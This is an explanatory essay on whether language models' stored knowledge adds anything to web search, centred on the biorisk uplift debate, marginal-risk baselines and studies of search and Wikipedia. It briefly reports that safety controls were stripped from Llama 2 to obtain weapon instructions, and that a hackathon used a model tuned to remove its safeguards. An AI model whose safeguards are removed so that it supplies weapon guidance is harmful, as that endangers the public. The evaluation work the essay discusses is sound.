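# Does a language model's stored knowledge add anything to web search?

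## Stored knowledge, search and the sceptic's argument

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of books, articles, code and web pages, and afterwards it can answer questions about tax law, metallurgy or medieval history without retrieving any documents. What a model can produce from its parameters alone is called its stored knowledge, or parametric knowledge. People wrote nearly all of it down first, and much of what they wrote is on the web, where anyone can look it up. Sceptics conclude that stored knowledge adds little to what a person with a search engine already has. Their opponents reply that a text can be on the web for years without helping the person who needs it.

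### How training leaves facts in a model

The parameters are numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into a prediction. They start out random. During training, software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then looks at the token the writer actually used and computes a penalty, the loss. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … and parameters θ, the loss is

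L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

An algorithm called gradient descent shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers this sum, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens.

A model that gives the last word of "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" a probability of one in a thousand incurs a loss of about 6.9 on that word (using natural logarithms), compared with about 0.1 if the probability is nine in ten. Grammar narrows the choice to a place name but doesn't determine which one, so the model can close most of that gap only if its parameters somehow encode the fact. Nobody labels it as a fact, and no file inside the model holds the sentence. Because the training text ranges from financial models to fan fiction, language models "learn something about almost everything", according to the AI developer Anthropic in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source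 of biorisk?* (2025).

Language models remember some facts better than others. Training adjusts a model's parameters each time a document repeats a fact, so models are poor at remembering long-tail facts, which appear in few documents. Their stored knowledge excludes events after the training data ends, and it usually doesn't include which document a fact came from.

### What search engines and retrieval do

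A search engine keeps the documents themselves. A program called a crawler follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. Another program builds an index, which lists the pages that contain each word, like the index of a book. When someone types a query, the engine collects the matching pages and ranks them by signals such as how prominently the rarer query words appear on a page and how many other pages link to it. Modern engines also match by meaning, so a query about "heart attack" can bring up a page on myocardial infarction.

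A web search returns a list of pages with their addresses. The person has to choose the query, open the pages, decide which to believe and work out how their information fits together. Many search engines now show a model-written summary above the list, which makes searching less distinct from asking a model.

In retrieval, software fetches documents from the web or a database and adds them to a language model's input before it answers. The model's parameters, θ, do not change. Researchers call a test closed-book if the model must answer without outside documents and open-book if it has them. A closed-book answer comes from p(answer | question; θ) and an open-book answer from p(answer | question, documents; θ). Because both use the same θ, the knowledge a model stored in training still affects how it reads the documents it is given.

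In a search agent, the model writes its own queries, reads the pages and repeats until it answers. Its stored knowledge can also affect which queries it writes.

### Why the answer matters

One of the most common reasons people give for saying that AI already exceeds any human being is the breadth of its knowledge. Anthropic makes a version of this claim, writing that models can develop a breadth across subfields of biology that human experts struggle to match. No virologist is also an expert in metallurgy and tax law, but virologists can look things up. If an ordinary person with a browser can easily find the same facts, then the model's breadth is no more significant than an encyclopedia's.

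SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, wrote a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions that are hard even for expert virologists with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting suggests that people may call such knowledge tacit only because no one can hold so many scattered pieces of information in their head, whereas a model can. If he is right, the breadth of a model's stored knowledge is useful. But his explanation is a conjecture, and better reasoning over familiar facts could have produced the same score.

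Safety policy depends on the answer too. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggested in the same article that developers leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of training data, to make models very hard to misuse. If stored knowledge adds nothing to search, leaving it out would protect no one, because the user or the model could look the material up.

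### The dispute over missing control groups

The question became a public dispute in 2023, when researchers and legislators began to ask whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. In an exercise for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), small groups of students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave relevant information, and the organisers concluded that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. No group tried the same task with only a search engine.

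Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators in July 2023 that certain steps in producing biological weapons involve knowledge that "can't be found on Google or in textbooks", according to testimony printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He said models could already fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Two months later the technology critic Tristan Harris told a Senate forum that his team had stripped the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 model for $800 and obtained weapon instructions from it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone can find that information on the internet, according to the Press Herald's sources.

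That October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) described a hackathon in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Participants with some training in biology put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, one of them tuned to remove its safeguards, and searched the web as needed to follow up on the models' suggestions. They found much, but not all, of what an attacker would need to know. Because every participant had both a model and the web, the hackathon could not show how much the models had contributed.

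The sharpest reply came from a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn. *Propaganda or Science* (2023) proposed a "Principle of Substitution", under which anyone who says that models add to the danger should have evidence that they provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere. If another source can replace the model "with only a little inconvenience", the model adds nothing. By this standard the MIT exercise was no evidence, and Amodei's testimony was weak evidence, since Anthropic had not published the data behind it. The essay also pointed out that Gopal and colleagues had graded the hackathon's participants against a checklist of the necessary information, compiled from online resources and scientific papers. Experts could therefore find the material by searching, but the hackathon had no control group to measure how much a non-expert could find.

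One of the hackathon paper's authors accepted part of the criticism in the LessWrong discussion of *Propaganda or Science*. The author wrote that a search control would have made the work considerably more rigorous, and that the team had discussed having one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper did not establish that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but defended the claim about future models. The author argued that a model's value lies in tutoring, because it can explain a protocol or an experimental design as a senior colleague would, which a textbook cannot do. A SecureBio employee in the same discussion agreed that none of the papers showed that current models raise the risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also objected that the hackathon paper offered no comparison with what the internet already makes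 available, and so no evidence of marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that of existing tools.

Researchers then began to include an internet-only control, a group that may use search engines and websites but no language model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) included one in a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Policy bodies meanwhile took up the sceptical position. Staff of a commission set up by Congress wrote in NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) that models do not significantly raise the risk because they provide no information beyond what is on the internet. In *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, cited the new studies as a lesson against premature regulation.

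*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. It reviews four tests of whether models help people gather information and plan an attack. The MIT exercise did not include a comparison with the internet. The research organisation RAND (45 participants) and OpenAI (100) each included one and found no statistically significant gain, while Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model without giving full details. Peppin and colleagues concluded that access to current models does not meaningfully increase the risk compared with having the internet alone. They added that information is only an early step, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

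The conclusion was fair, but it rested on limited evidence. The samples were small, so a real gain could have failed to reach statistical significance. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four tests, and the newest models named, GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now several generations old. The review also points out that nobody in the RAND trial had a model but no internet access, so the trial could not show what a model contributes on its own.

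Brent and McKelvey (2025), however, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user, and that safety assessments had relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They supported this with dialogues in which models gave accurate technical guidance, but these again don't show what a user could have found by searching. Later controlled trials had mixed results. Scale AI reported that novices with models consistently outperformed an internet-only group on written tasks, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found no significant difference in a laboratory.

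### The argument in five premises

"It's all on the internet" is a slogan, and it needs several further assumptions before it supports the conclusion that stored knowledge adds little. None of the sceptics lists them all. Written out, the argument runs:

1. **Coverage.** People wrote down what the model has stored, and a searcher can reach it.
2. **Discovery.** The searcher will know what to look for.
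3. **Use.** Judging the results and combining them costs the searcher little.
4. **Fidelity.** The stored copy is no better than its source.
5. **Machine search.** Once an AI system can search, any advantage it still has comes from reading and reasoning, not from storage.

Zuckerberg's retort and the NSCEB paper rely on coverage, the claim that the information already exists somewhere, which Amodei's testimony denies. Even if that claim is true, a given person may never find the page. The NSCEB paper grants that models may quickly help both experts and amateurs to collect and synthesise biological information. This is consistent with coverage, but it weakens the argument that models don't help people find or use the information.

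A commenter in the forum discussion *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* stated the sceptical position on those two premises: with "half decent background knowledge" and a few hours of googling, a person could replicate what the model provides. This is less reassuring about newcomers, who lack the background to know the right search terms and tell a sound source from a poor one. Götting makes the opposing case for newcomers in the Transformer article: they can type a question and get a synthesised answer, or can end up "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces". Anthropic adds that the web is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck.

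1a3orn answers arguments from convenience by supposing that nobody had invented modern web search until 2020. Alarmed researchers could then have written that search engines made dangerous knowledge much easier to reach, even while providing nothing unavailable in print, and few people would think this a good enough reason to ban them. This has force as an argument about regulation, but on capability the example supports the arguments from convenience, because web search plainly changed what people could find out without adding any new facts to the world's libraries.

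In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the hackathon paper, a critic named Stuart called a model a "hallucinatory way to access information freely available via Google and textbooks". Hallucination is the usual word for a model confidently making things up. His complaint assumes that a model should be judged by how faithfully it reproduces its sources, and a copy that sometimes garbles the original looks like a poor substitute for it. That assumption would fail if a model trained on many accounts of the same matter were right more often than the page a searcher happens to open. Anthropic has roughly this in mind when it suggests that advanced models may serve as a guide to reliable information.

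Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the most prominent advocate of the machine-search premise, though he is not a sceptic about AI. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) reports that, at a conference in June 2025, he described an ideal system as a very small model with superhuman reasoning, an enormous amount of text in its input and access to every tool. It would not matter whether the model itself contained the relevant knowledge. He said that using models as databases is "sort of ridiculous" because they are slow, expensive and badly broken when used that way.

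Altman's position is compatible with large benefits from AI, which makes the machine-search premise harder to test than the others. If people with a model do far better than people with the internet, the model may have recalled facts that they would never have found, or it may have read and reasoned better than they did about facts that anyone could find. These explanations are easy to confuse. For example, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion wrote that someone who wants a custom web application could spend hours learning online how to build one, but that it is much easier to ask ChatGPT to do it. That is a good reply to the claim that using search results takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether the help came from remembered programming facts or from skill in applying them. Only an experiment that varies what a model remembers while holding its search tools and reasoning ability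 fixed could separate the two.

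## Choosing the baseline that marginal value is measured against

Marginal value is a difference between two scores. Suppose a group of people attempt a task with a set of resources B, and S(B) is their average score. If they also receive a resource r, its marginal value is

MV(r | B) = S(B + r) − S(B)

We have to specify the baseline, the set B, before we can say how much a language model adds. The same model may add a great deal if B is only a library card, and nothing if B already includes a copy of that model.

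The score S also depends on choices about who the people are, how long they have and what counts as success. A model that explains balance sheets may help a first-year student a lot and an accountant not at all. A model's advantage can shrink when people have more time, because a searcher who may not get past the first few results in an hour can read a textbook in a month. A pass mark can exaggerate a gain or hide it. If a model raises someone's score from 40 to 55, that person goes from failing to passing when the pass mark is 50, but fails either way when it is 60.

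Researchers have begun to write these choices down in advance. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) set a minimum and a maximum background for their "non-experts". In biology, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, but could not have completed a major or minor in the field.

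They also distinguished between creating a plan and improving one. One group planned with a model from the start. The others planned with a traditional search engine, and some of them came back on a second day to revise their plans with the model. Gupta and colleagues call the difference between the groups' first-day plans generative uplift, and the difference between the revised plans and the originals revisionist uplift. Part of any revisionist uplift could come from the extra day, since nobody spent a second day revising without a model.

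*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a template for stating results. A claim should specify the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome and size of the effect, the comparison condition and the period of study. Zuckerberg's retort that anyone can find the information on the internet includes a comparison condition, but it describes the people only as "anyone" and leaves out the task, the period and the measure of success.

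### Differences and ratios

Uplift compares the score with a model, S₁, to the score without one, S₀. Researchers report it in two ways:

difference = S₁ − S₀

ratio = S₁ / S₀

A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 30% to 60% are both doublings, but among a thousand people the first means ten more successes and the second means three hundred more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms for this reason. For example, a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths, because heart attacks already kill far more people.

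If scores cannot exceed 100%, a higher baseline also lowers the largest ratio a model can reach. That maximum is 1/S₀, which is 4 for a baseline of 25% and 2 for a baseline of 50%. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) identifies this problem in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of an internet baseline of 25% and set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that baseline, so a group using the model would have to score 125% to reach it. Anthropic had not stated whether scores could exceed 100%.

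When the baseline is very low, as it easily can be in tasks with many steps, small differences produce large ratios. Suppose a task has five independent steps and a person has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of finishing becomes 0.6⁵, or about 8%. This result can be described as a 20% improvement per step, a gain of about five percentage points overall, or a 2.5-fold increase in success. Readers can work out all three figures if they know both S₀ and S₁, but not from the ratio alone.

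Even experts can find S₀ hard to guess. In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reflections by a researcher who had helped run a laboratory trial with 153 novices. The researcher wrote that one of the trial's main contributions was settling a major disagreement about how well novices would do without a model.

### Marginal risk and its critics

AI policy has its own version of marginal value, called marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors set out a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is how much the models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search.

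Their framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and his co-authors applied the framework to seven published studies, they found six of the analyses incomplete.

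Two examples in the paper show that an existing tool does not always make the marginal risk small. The paper rates the risk as low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. It rates the risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, although Photoshop had long made such images possible. Once someone has fine-tuned an open model for the purpose, people without editing skills can use it far more easily than Photoshop.

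The paper is less careful about text. As an example of a model that only duplicates an existing risk, it describes one that provides biological information available on Wikipedia. The information is the same, but a person gains nothing from the model only if they would otherwise have found and understood the article. The example therefore assumes the discovery and use premises.

Kapoor and his co-authors acknowledge that their framework covers only known risks and provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its harms. Most critics object instead to the baselines companies choose. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of AI developers. Possible baselines included human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen organisations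 with published policies referred to competitors' models in some way. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose people score 20 on some dangerous task with the internet alone, and five successive models each raise the score by 4 points. Each model adds only 4 points over the previous one, but the fifth adds 20 over the internet alone. Williams and colleagues call this accumulation the "boiling frog" effect, and *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, calls it "risk creep". When the Forum compared its members' policies, it found that Anthropic's initial assessments used a fixed 2023 baseline, whereas Meta looked for outcomes that existing tools, including other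 companies' models, could not already produce. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether their baseline includes modern AI.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models, a standard the article calls a "moving target". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons between successive open releases as a "slippery slope".

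David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, objects to the whole idea of marginal risk in *marginal risk is bs*. He argues that a laboratory can't excuse its careless handling of dangerous pathogens by pointing to another laboratory that is equally careless. A developer can also make any marginal increase in risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps.

A commenter replied with an example in which several developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three. The third adds less than three percentage points, although it is as dangerous as the others. By the same calculation, a single developer would create a risk of 72%.

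Krueger's objection is about what people should be allowed to do, and measuring marginal value does not settle that. But the commenter's example matters for measurement. A resource can have a low marginal value simply because the baseline already contains something similar.

### What an uplift trial compares

The baseline in most uplift trials is a person with the internet. In the planning trials that Anthropic ran, one group had basic internet resources and the other had Claude as well. The uplift was therefore

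S(person + internet + model) − S(person + internet)

The model in this formula can recall facts, reason about them, explain them in simpler words and, in many products, run its own web searches. People in the treatment group get all of these abilities at once, so even a large uplift does not show how much of the help came from the model's stored knowledge.

A small uplift is also ambiguous because, as METR points out, a trial measures a model's capability together with people's ability to use it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. A model's stored knowledge cannot improve people's scores if they do not ask about it.

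Researchers can switch off a model's search tool, or allow one question and no follow-up. Stored knowledge is harder to remove, because the model uses the same parameters to store knowledge and to reason.

### A two-by-two design

To isolate stored knowledge, researchers could leave the person out and test four versions of a standalone model. Two versions have a large amount of stored knowledge and two have little. Within each pair, one can retrieve documents and the other cannot. All four reason equally well and answer the same questions. Here are some invented scores out of 100:

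| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Little stored knowledge | 20 | 50 |
| Much stored knowledge | 45 | 55 |

Without retrieval, the extra stored knowledge adds 45 − 20 = 25 points. With retrieval, it adds only 55 − 50 = 5. Retrieval lowers the marginal value of stored knowledge, so the two are substitutes. Likewise, retrieval adds 30 points to a model with little stored knowledge but only 10 to a model with a lot.

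A single number, the interaction, captures the relationship:

I = S(both) − S(memory only) − S(retrieval only) + S(neither)

Here the interaction is 55 − 45 − 50 + 20 = −20. A negative interaction means that the resources are substitutes, and a positive one that they are complements. If the score with both resources were 80 instead of 55, memory would add 30 points with retrieval and 25 without it, so the interaction would be +5. This could happen if a model needed background knowledge to write good queries or to recognise which of several conflicting pages was right. At a score of 75, the interaction would be zero, and each resource would add the same number of points with or without the other.

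With the original scores, memory and retrieval together add 35 points, from 20 to 55. Memory contributes 25 points if it is added before retrieval, which is what a closed-book test would measure, and 5 if it is added afterwards. Averaging the two orders, a method economists call the Shapley value, gives 15 points to memory and 20 to retrieval. Altman's view is that a system with every tool need not contain the knowledge itself. The relevant figure for testing that view is 5, not the average, because his system already has retrieval.

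Whether memory and retrieval are complements also depends on whether gains are measured in points or ratios. When the model with both scores 80, they are complements in points but substitutes in ratios, because memory multiplies the score by 2.25 without retrieval (45/20) and by only 1.6 with it (80/50). They would be complements in ratios only if the model with both scored more than 112.5 out of 100, so points are the better measure for this purpose.

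The questions also have to be hard enough. If a model could score 90 out of 100 with either resource alone, adding the other could raise its score by at most 10 points. Memory and retrieval would look like substitutes even if they worked very well together on harder questions.

Keeping reasoning equal is the hardest part. Larger models usually remember more and reason better, so comparing a large model with a small one doesn't separate the effects of knowledge and reasoning. A developer could train two models of the same size in the same way, but leave all texts on one subject out of one model's training data. But those texts may also teach a model how to reason about the subject. A developer could instead ask a single model about events before and after its training data ends. This keeps reasoning ability the same, but the newer questions may be harder, or their answers easier to find online.

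### When the internet includes a model

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, quote a definition in which uplift studies compare a model with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". But many search engines include AI answers, so a participant in an internet-only group can receive a model's help without asking for it. Researchers who want a control group without AI have to block those answers as well as chatbots.

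Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. They conclude that AI's spread into everyday work makes it harder both to define a control condition and to prevent contamination, which happens when the control group uses the tool under test. If a fraction c of the control group gets the full benefit of the model, then

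measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

If the true uplift is 20 points and a quarter of the control group uses the model, the trial would find an uplift of about 15. Readers might conclude that the model is less useful, when the result is lower because people in the control group used it too.

Suppose people score 30 using a web without AI answers, 40 using today's web, and 50 using a dedicated model. The model's uplift is 20 points over the AI-free web and 10 over today's web. Both figures are correct, but the 10-point uplift is not evidence that models add little to what people wrote, because AI answers had already raised the score on today's web by 10 points.

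Blocking AI answers does not restore the internet as it was before language models, because model-written pages remain in the search results and language models may help the search engine match pages to queries. Participants may also have learned something about the task from a chatbot before the trial began. Conversely, people who are used to asking chatbots may be out of practice at searching, which would lower the control group's score and inflate the measured uplift.

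Blocking AI answers gives the internet-only group a version of the internet that most people no longer use. This is still the better comparison for testing the sceptic's claim that people could find the same facts in what other people have written. To predict the effect of releasing a new model, researchers would do better to leave AI answers on, because people would have those answers even without it.

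## What web search and online reference did for individuals

Web search is now part of the baseline, but before chatbots became common, researchers could still compare people who had a search engine or an online encyclopedia with people who did not. In the notation above, they measured something like MV(web | library), whereas an uplift trial measures MV(model | web). Because most of the facts people looked up already existed in print, these studies test whether easier access to existing text makes people more capable.

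### Speed and accuracy on set questions

The most direct comparison is *A day without a search engine*, by Chen, Jeon and Kim (2013). They took a random sample of queries from a major search engine, discarded those that only made sense online, such as a search for a particular website, and turned the rest into questions. At the University of Michigan, each searcher tried to answer five questions using either the web or a research library. According to their 2010 draft, the library group could use the catalogue and the shelves, and could consult a reference librarian on two of the five questions. An observer timed each search, and searchers earned more money for better answers.

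People searching the web found an answer to every question, while people searching the library found answers to 87% to 90% of them. When both groups found an answer, the search took 7 minutes on average on the web and 22 in the library. A second set of questions, originally sent to an online reference service, took 9 minutes on the web and 19 in the library. On factual questions, 66% of the web group's answers were correct, compared with 43% of the library group's.

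The library group had a large collection and professional help, so most answers were available to it. Using the web still saved people most of their search time and made their answers more accurate. The web group almost always found an answer, but a third of its factual answers were wrong. The choice of questions also favoured the web because people had first asked them there, a limitation noted in the 2010 draft. For questions from the reference service, raters judged the library's sources better overall.

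Experienced professionals improved too. Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling gave eight clinical scenarios to 75 Australian doctors and clinical nurse consultants with an average of 17 years of experience, according to *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*. One question was whether current evidence supports putting drainage tubes in the eardrums of a child with normal hearing, which it does not. The clinicians answered unaided, then looked for evidence in an online retrieval system, with about ten minutes for each question. The proportion of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%.

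The professional groups had very different scores before they searched, but afterwards the differences were no longer statistically significant. On these questions, a clinician who remembered less could largely catch up by searching. The experiment had no group that answered twice without searching, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again.

In a small proportion of cases, clinicians who searched replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and this could cancel most of the benefit. McKibbon and Fridsma asked 23 physicians to answer 46 questions using whichever sources they preferred. The physicians spent about 13 minutes on each question, but *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* reports that the number of correct answers rose only from 18 to 19. Five of the 46 answers (about 11%) went from right to wrong, so six must have gone from wrong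 to right. In two studies of Medline, a database of medical literature, Hersh and colleagues found that 4.5% and 10.5% of answers went from right to wrong.

### When people choose what to look up

Researchers supplied the questions in these experiments. In *Restricted Access*, Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Souza (2022) instead let students in Malawi use Wikipedia without giving them questions to answer. The students attended four government boarding schools, where they had no internet and could be suspended for having a phone. The researchers randomly chose 301 of the 1,508 students to use Wikipedia in a supervised classroom on evenings and weekends for one school year. The devices blocked everything except Wikipedia and its companion dictionary.

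The average student spent 29 hours there, about a fifth of it on pages related to the school syllabus, and opened 878 different pages. English exam scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a median student past about 4% of classmates. Among students who started below the median, English scores rose by 0.20 standard deviations and biology scores by 0.14. Students above the median showed no improvement in either subject.

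Derksen and colleagues also tested whether students could find information. They gave each student a connected device and asked how many stars are in the Milky Way. Within two minutes, 58% of the Wikipedia group had the right answer, compared with 39% of the control group. Two weeks earlier, each student had drawn one question about the news and one about a school subject, and the researchers had promised a prize for each correct answer when they returned. The Wikipedia group did better by 9 percentage points on the news question and 11 on the school question, although all students could use the school library, their notes and their teachers. The true advantage may have been larger, because control students often asked classmates in the Wikipedia group to search for them.

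Derksen and colleagues cite several studies in which full internet access did not improve academic performance. In one, students mostly used it for videos, games and social media. Simply giving schools more books has often not helped either. The Malawian students may have benefited because Wikipedia was easy to read and covered subjects they cared about, and because they couldn't turn to the rest of the web instead.

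Even so, some important false beliefs went uncorrected. *Access to Online Information is Not Sex Education* (Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Nordstrom, 2026) reports what the same students knew about pregnancy and HIV. Researchers asked them four questions that the relevant Wikipedia pages answered, gave them printed copies of the questions, and asked again weeks later. At the end of the school year, fewer than 5% of students answered any given HIV question correctly. Five to seven years later, when most of them had smartphones, the figure was still at most 15%. Access to Wikipedia had made no measurable difference.

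Most of the students who answered incorrectly were certain of their answers, so they had no reason to search. Once the researchers told them the facts and cited the United Nations, most answered correctly. These students could find information when they had a question and a prize to win, but people rarely look up something they think they already know.

In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) tested whether an encyclopedia influences even scientists, who already search for information as part of their work. Thompson and Hanley paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on advanced chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, then uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. They used software to measure how closely the wording of new papers in 50 journals resembled each article before and after the upload. The articles they held back showed how much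 the wording of chemistry papers would have changed anyway.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the average similarity started at about 1.5, and uploading an article raised it by 0.033 relative to the control articles. The average is small because most chemistry papers are unrelated to any one topic. Thompson and Hanley found the effect concentrated among the most closely related papers, and they roughly estimated that each article influenced about 250 of them to some extent. The effect was larger in the introductions of papers than in their methods sections, which suggests that chemists used Wikipedia to place their work in its field, much as they would use a review article.

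The topics came from textbooks and university syllabuses, so the information was already available to chemists. Uploading summaries to an encyclopedia where chemists would come across them still changed what they wrote. This is evidence that even experts need more than for a fact to be available somewhere. It is weaker evidence that the summaries made chemists more capable, because a paper can borrow an encyclopedia's wording without being any better. Papers related to the uploaded articles were cited about as often as papers related to those that were not uploaded.

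### Who gained most

The chemistry articles most strongly influenced papers from the richest countries, and Thompson and Hanley found no effect on papers from the poorest. Scientists in poor countries may use Wikipedia less or be unable to read the journal articles it cites. The topics, which came from leading American and British universities, may also have been less relevant to them.

Norwegian data show a similar divide among ordinary workers. A public programme with limited funds brought broadband to municipalities at different times between 2001 and 2007. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, used the staggered timing to separate broadband's effects from those of other economic changes. As broadband became available, wages, employment and productivity rose among people with a college or university degree and fell among those without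 one.

Akerman and colleagues suggest that broadband helps people with tasks that involve solving problems, communicating and handling information, but replaces people in routine tasks. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, adds that workers who lost routine tasks may have moved to others at which they were less productive. The Norwegian result is only indirect evidence about access to information, because firms used broadband for much more than looking things up, including email and online ordering, and because a degree reflects the kind of job a person has as well as what they know.

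Prior knowledge seems to have had two opposite effects on how much people benefited. People who knew less had more to learn, which would explain why search narrowed the gap between groups of clinicians and why only the weaker students in Malawi improved in their exams. But prior knowledge also helped people use what they found, which may be part of the reason educated workers in Norway gained.

Whether search mainly replaced a person's knowledge or mainly complemented it probably depended on the type of task. When somebody else had set a question with a short answer, search could replace much of what a person would otherwise have needed to remember. Search and knowledge were more often complements when people had to come up with the question themselves and use the answer in a larger piece of work. This pattern rests on a handful of very different studies, and one result does not fit it. In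 the Malawian prize quiz, which used set questions, access raised scores on the news question by 15 points among the stronger students and by a statistically insignificant 3 points among the weaker ones.

### Memory, confidence and practical skill

People who perform well with web search may learn little from using it. In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported in *Science* that people remember less when they expect to be able to look the information up later. The press called this the "Google effect". In the study's first experiment, people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colours of various words. They were slower with words related to computers, which the psychologists took as a sign that difficult questions made people think of searching.

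Later attempts to repeat that experiment have not confirmed its result. Camerer and colleagues found no significant effect in 2018 (p = 0.45 with all the data combined), according to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, a record of replication attempts. They had to reconstruct parts of the procedure because the original team had not supplied its materials. A later attempt, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, was also inconclusive. Neither attempt tested the 2011 paper's separate memory experiments, in which people recalled fewer statements if they believed a computer had saved them. McGill University's *digital amnesia has been exaggerated* argues that the public alarm went well beyond the evidence.

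Experiments with real searches better support a more modest claim. The Hechinger Report describes a 2021 paper, *Information without knowledge*, in which people who searched for information learned less of it than people who simply read the same information on a screen.

Searching can also make people overestimate what they know. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported in 2015 that people who had just looked up explanations online rated their own ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly than people who had not searched rated theirs. In the Michigan experiment, the web group was more confident than the library group that its answers were correct. That confidence was partly justified, since the web group was right more often, but it would not have helped anyone notice the third of factual answers that were wrong.

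Neither result cancels the gains people made while they were online. The results matter when someone has to act without looking things up, or has to recognise that something has gone wrong. The political scientist Michael Kenney and other scholars of terrorism reached a related conclusion about the instruction manuals that extremist groups posted online in the 2000s. They argued that reading such manuals rarely replaced practice and personal instruction. The manuals varied in quality, and much of the necessary skill was judgement that people acquire by doing. Their evidence came from cases known to investigators, which may not be typical.

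### How far the pattern carries over to language models

The history of search suggests that a tool can add something without providing new facts. 1a3orn's Principle of Substitution disregards a little inconvenience. In the Michigan experiment, that inconvenience was 15 extra minutes on a typical question, and the people who avoided it by searching the web were right more often.

The same studies show how much room search left for improvement. A faster tool could save at most 7 minutes on a typical question from the Michigan experiment, but a third of the web group's factual answers were wrong, as were half of the clinicians' answers after searching. A language model could therefore add more by being accurate than by being fast, at least on short questions. Search engines and online medical references have improved since those experiments, so there may now be less room for improvement.

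People who use a search engine or an encyclopedia have to apply what they read to their own case, whereas a model can do part of this work by writing an answer for the situation the user describes. If educated people gained more from the internet because they were better at this work, models could help novices on tasks where search did not. But clinicians sometimes gave up correct answers even when they could see where the information came from. An answer from a model's stored knowledge usually comes without a source, so users may find it even harder to judge.

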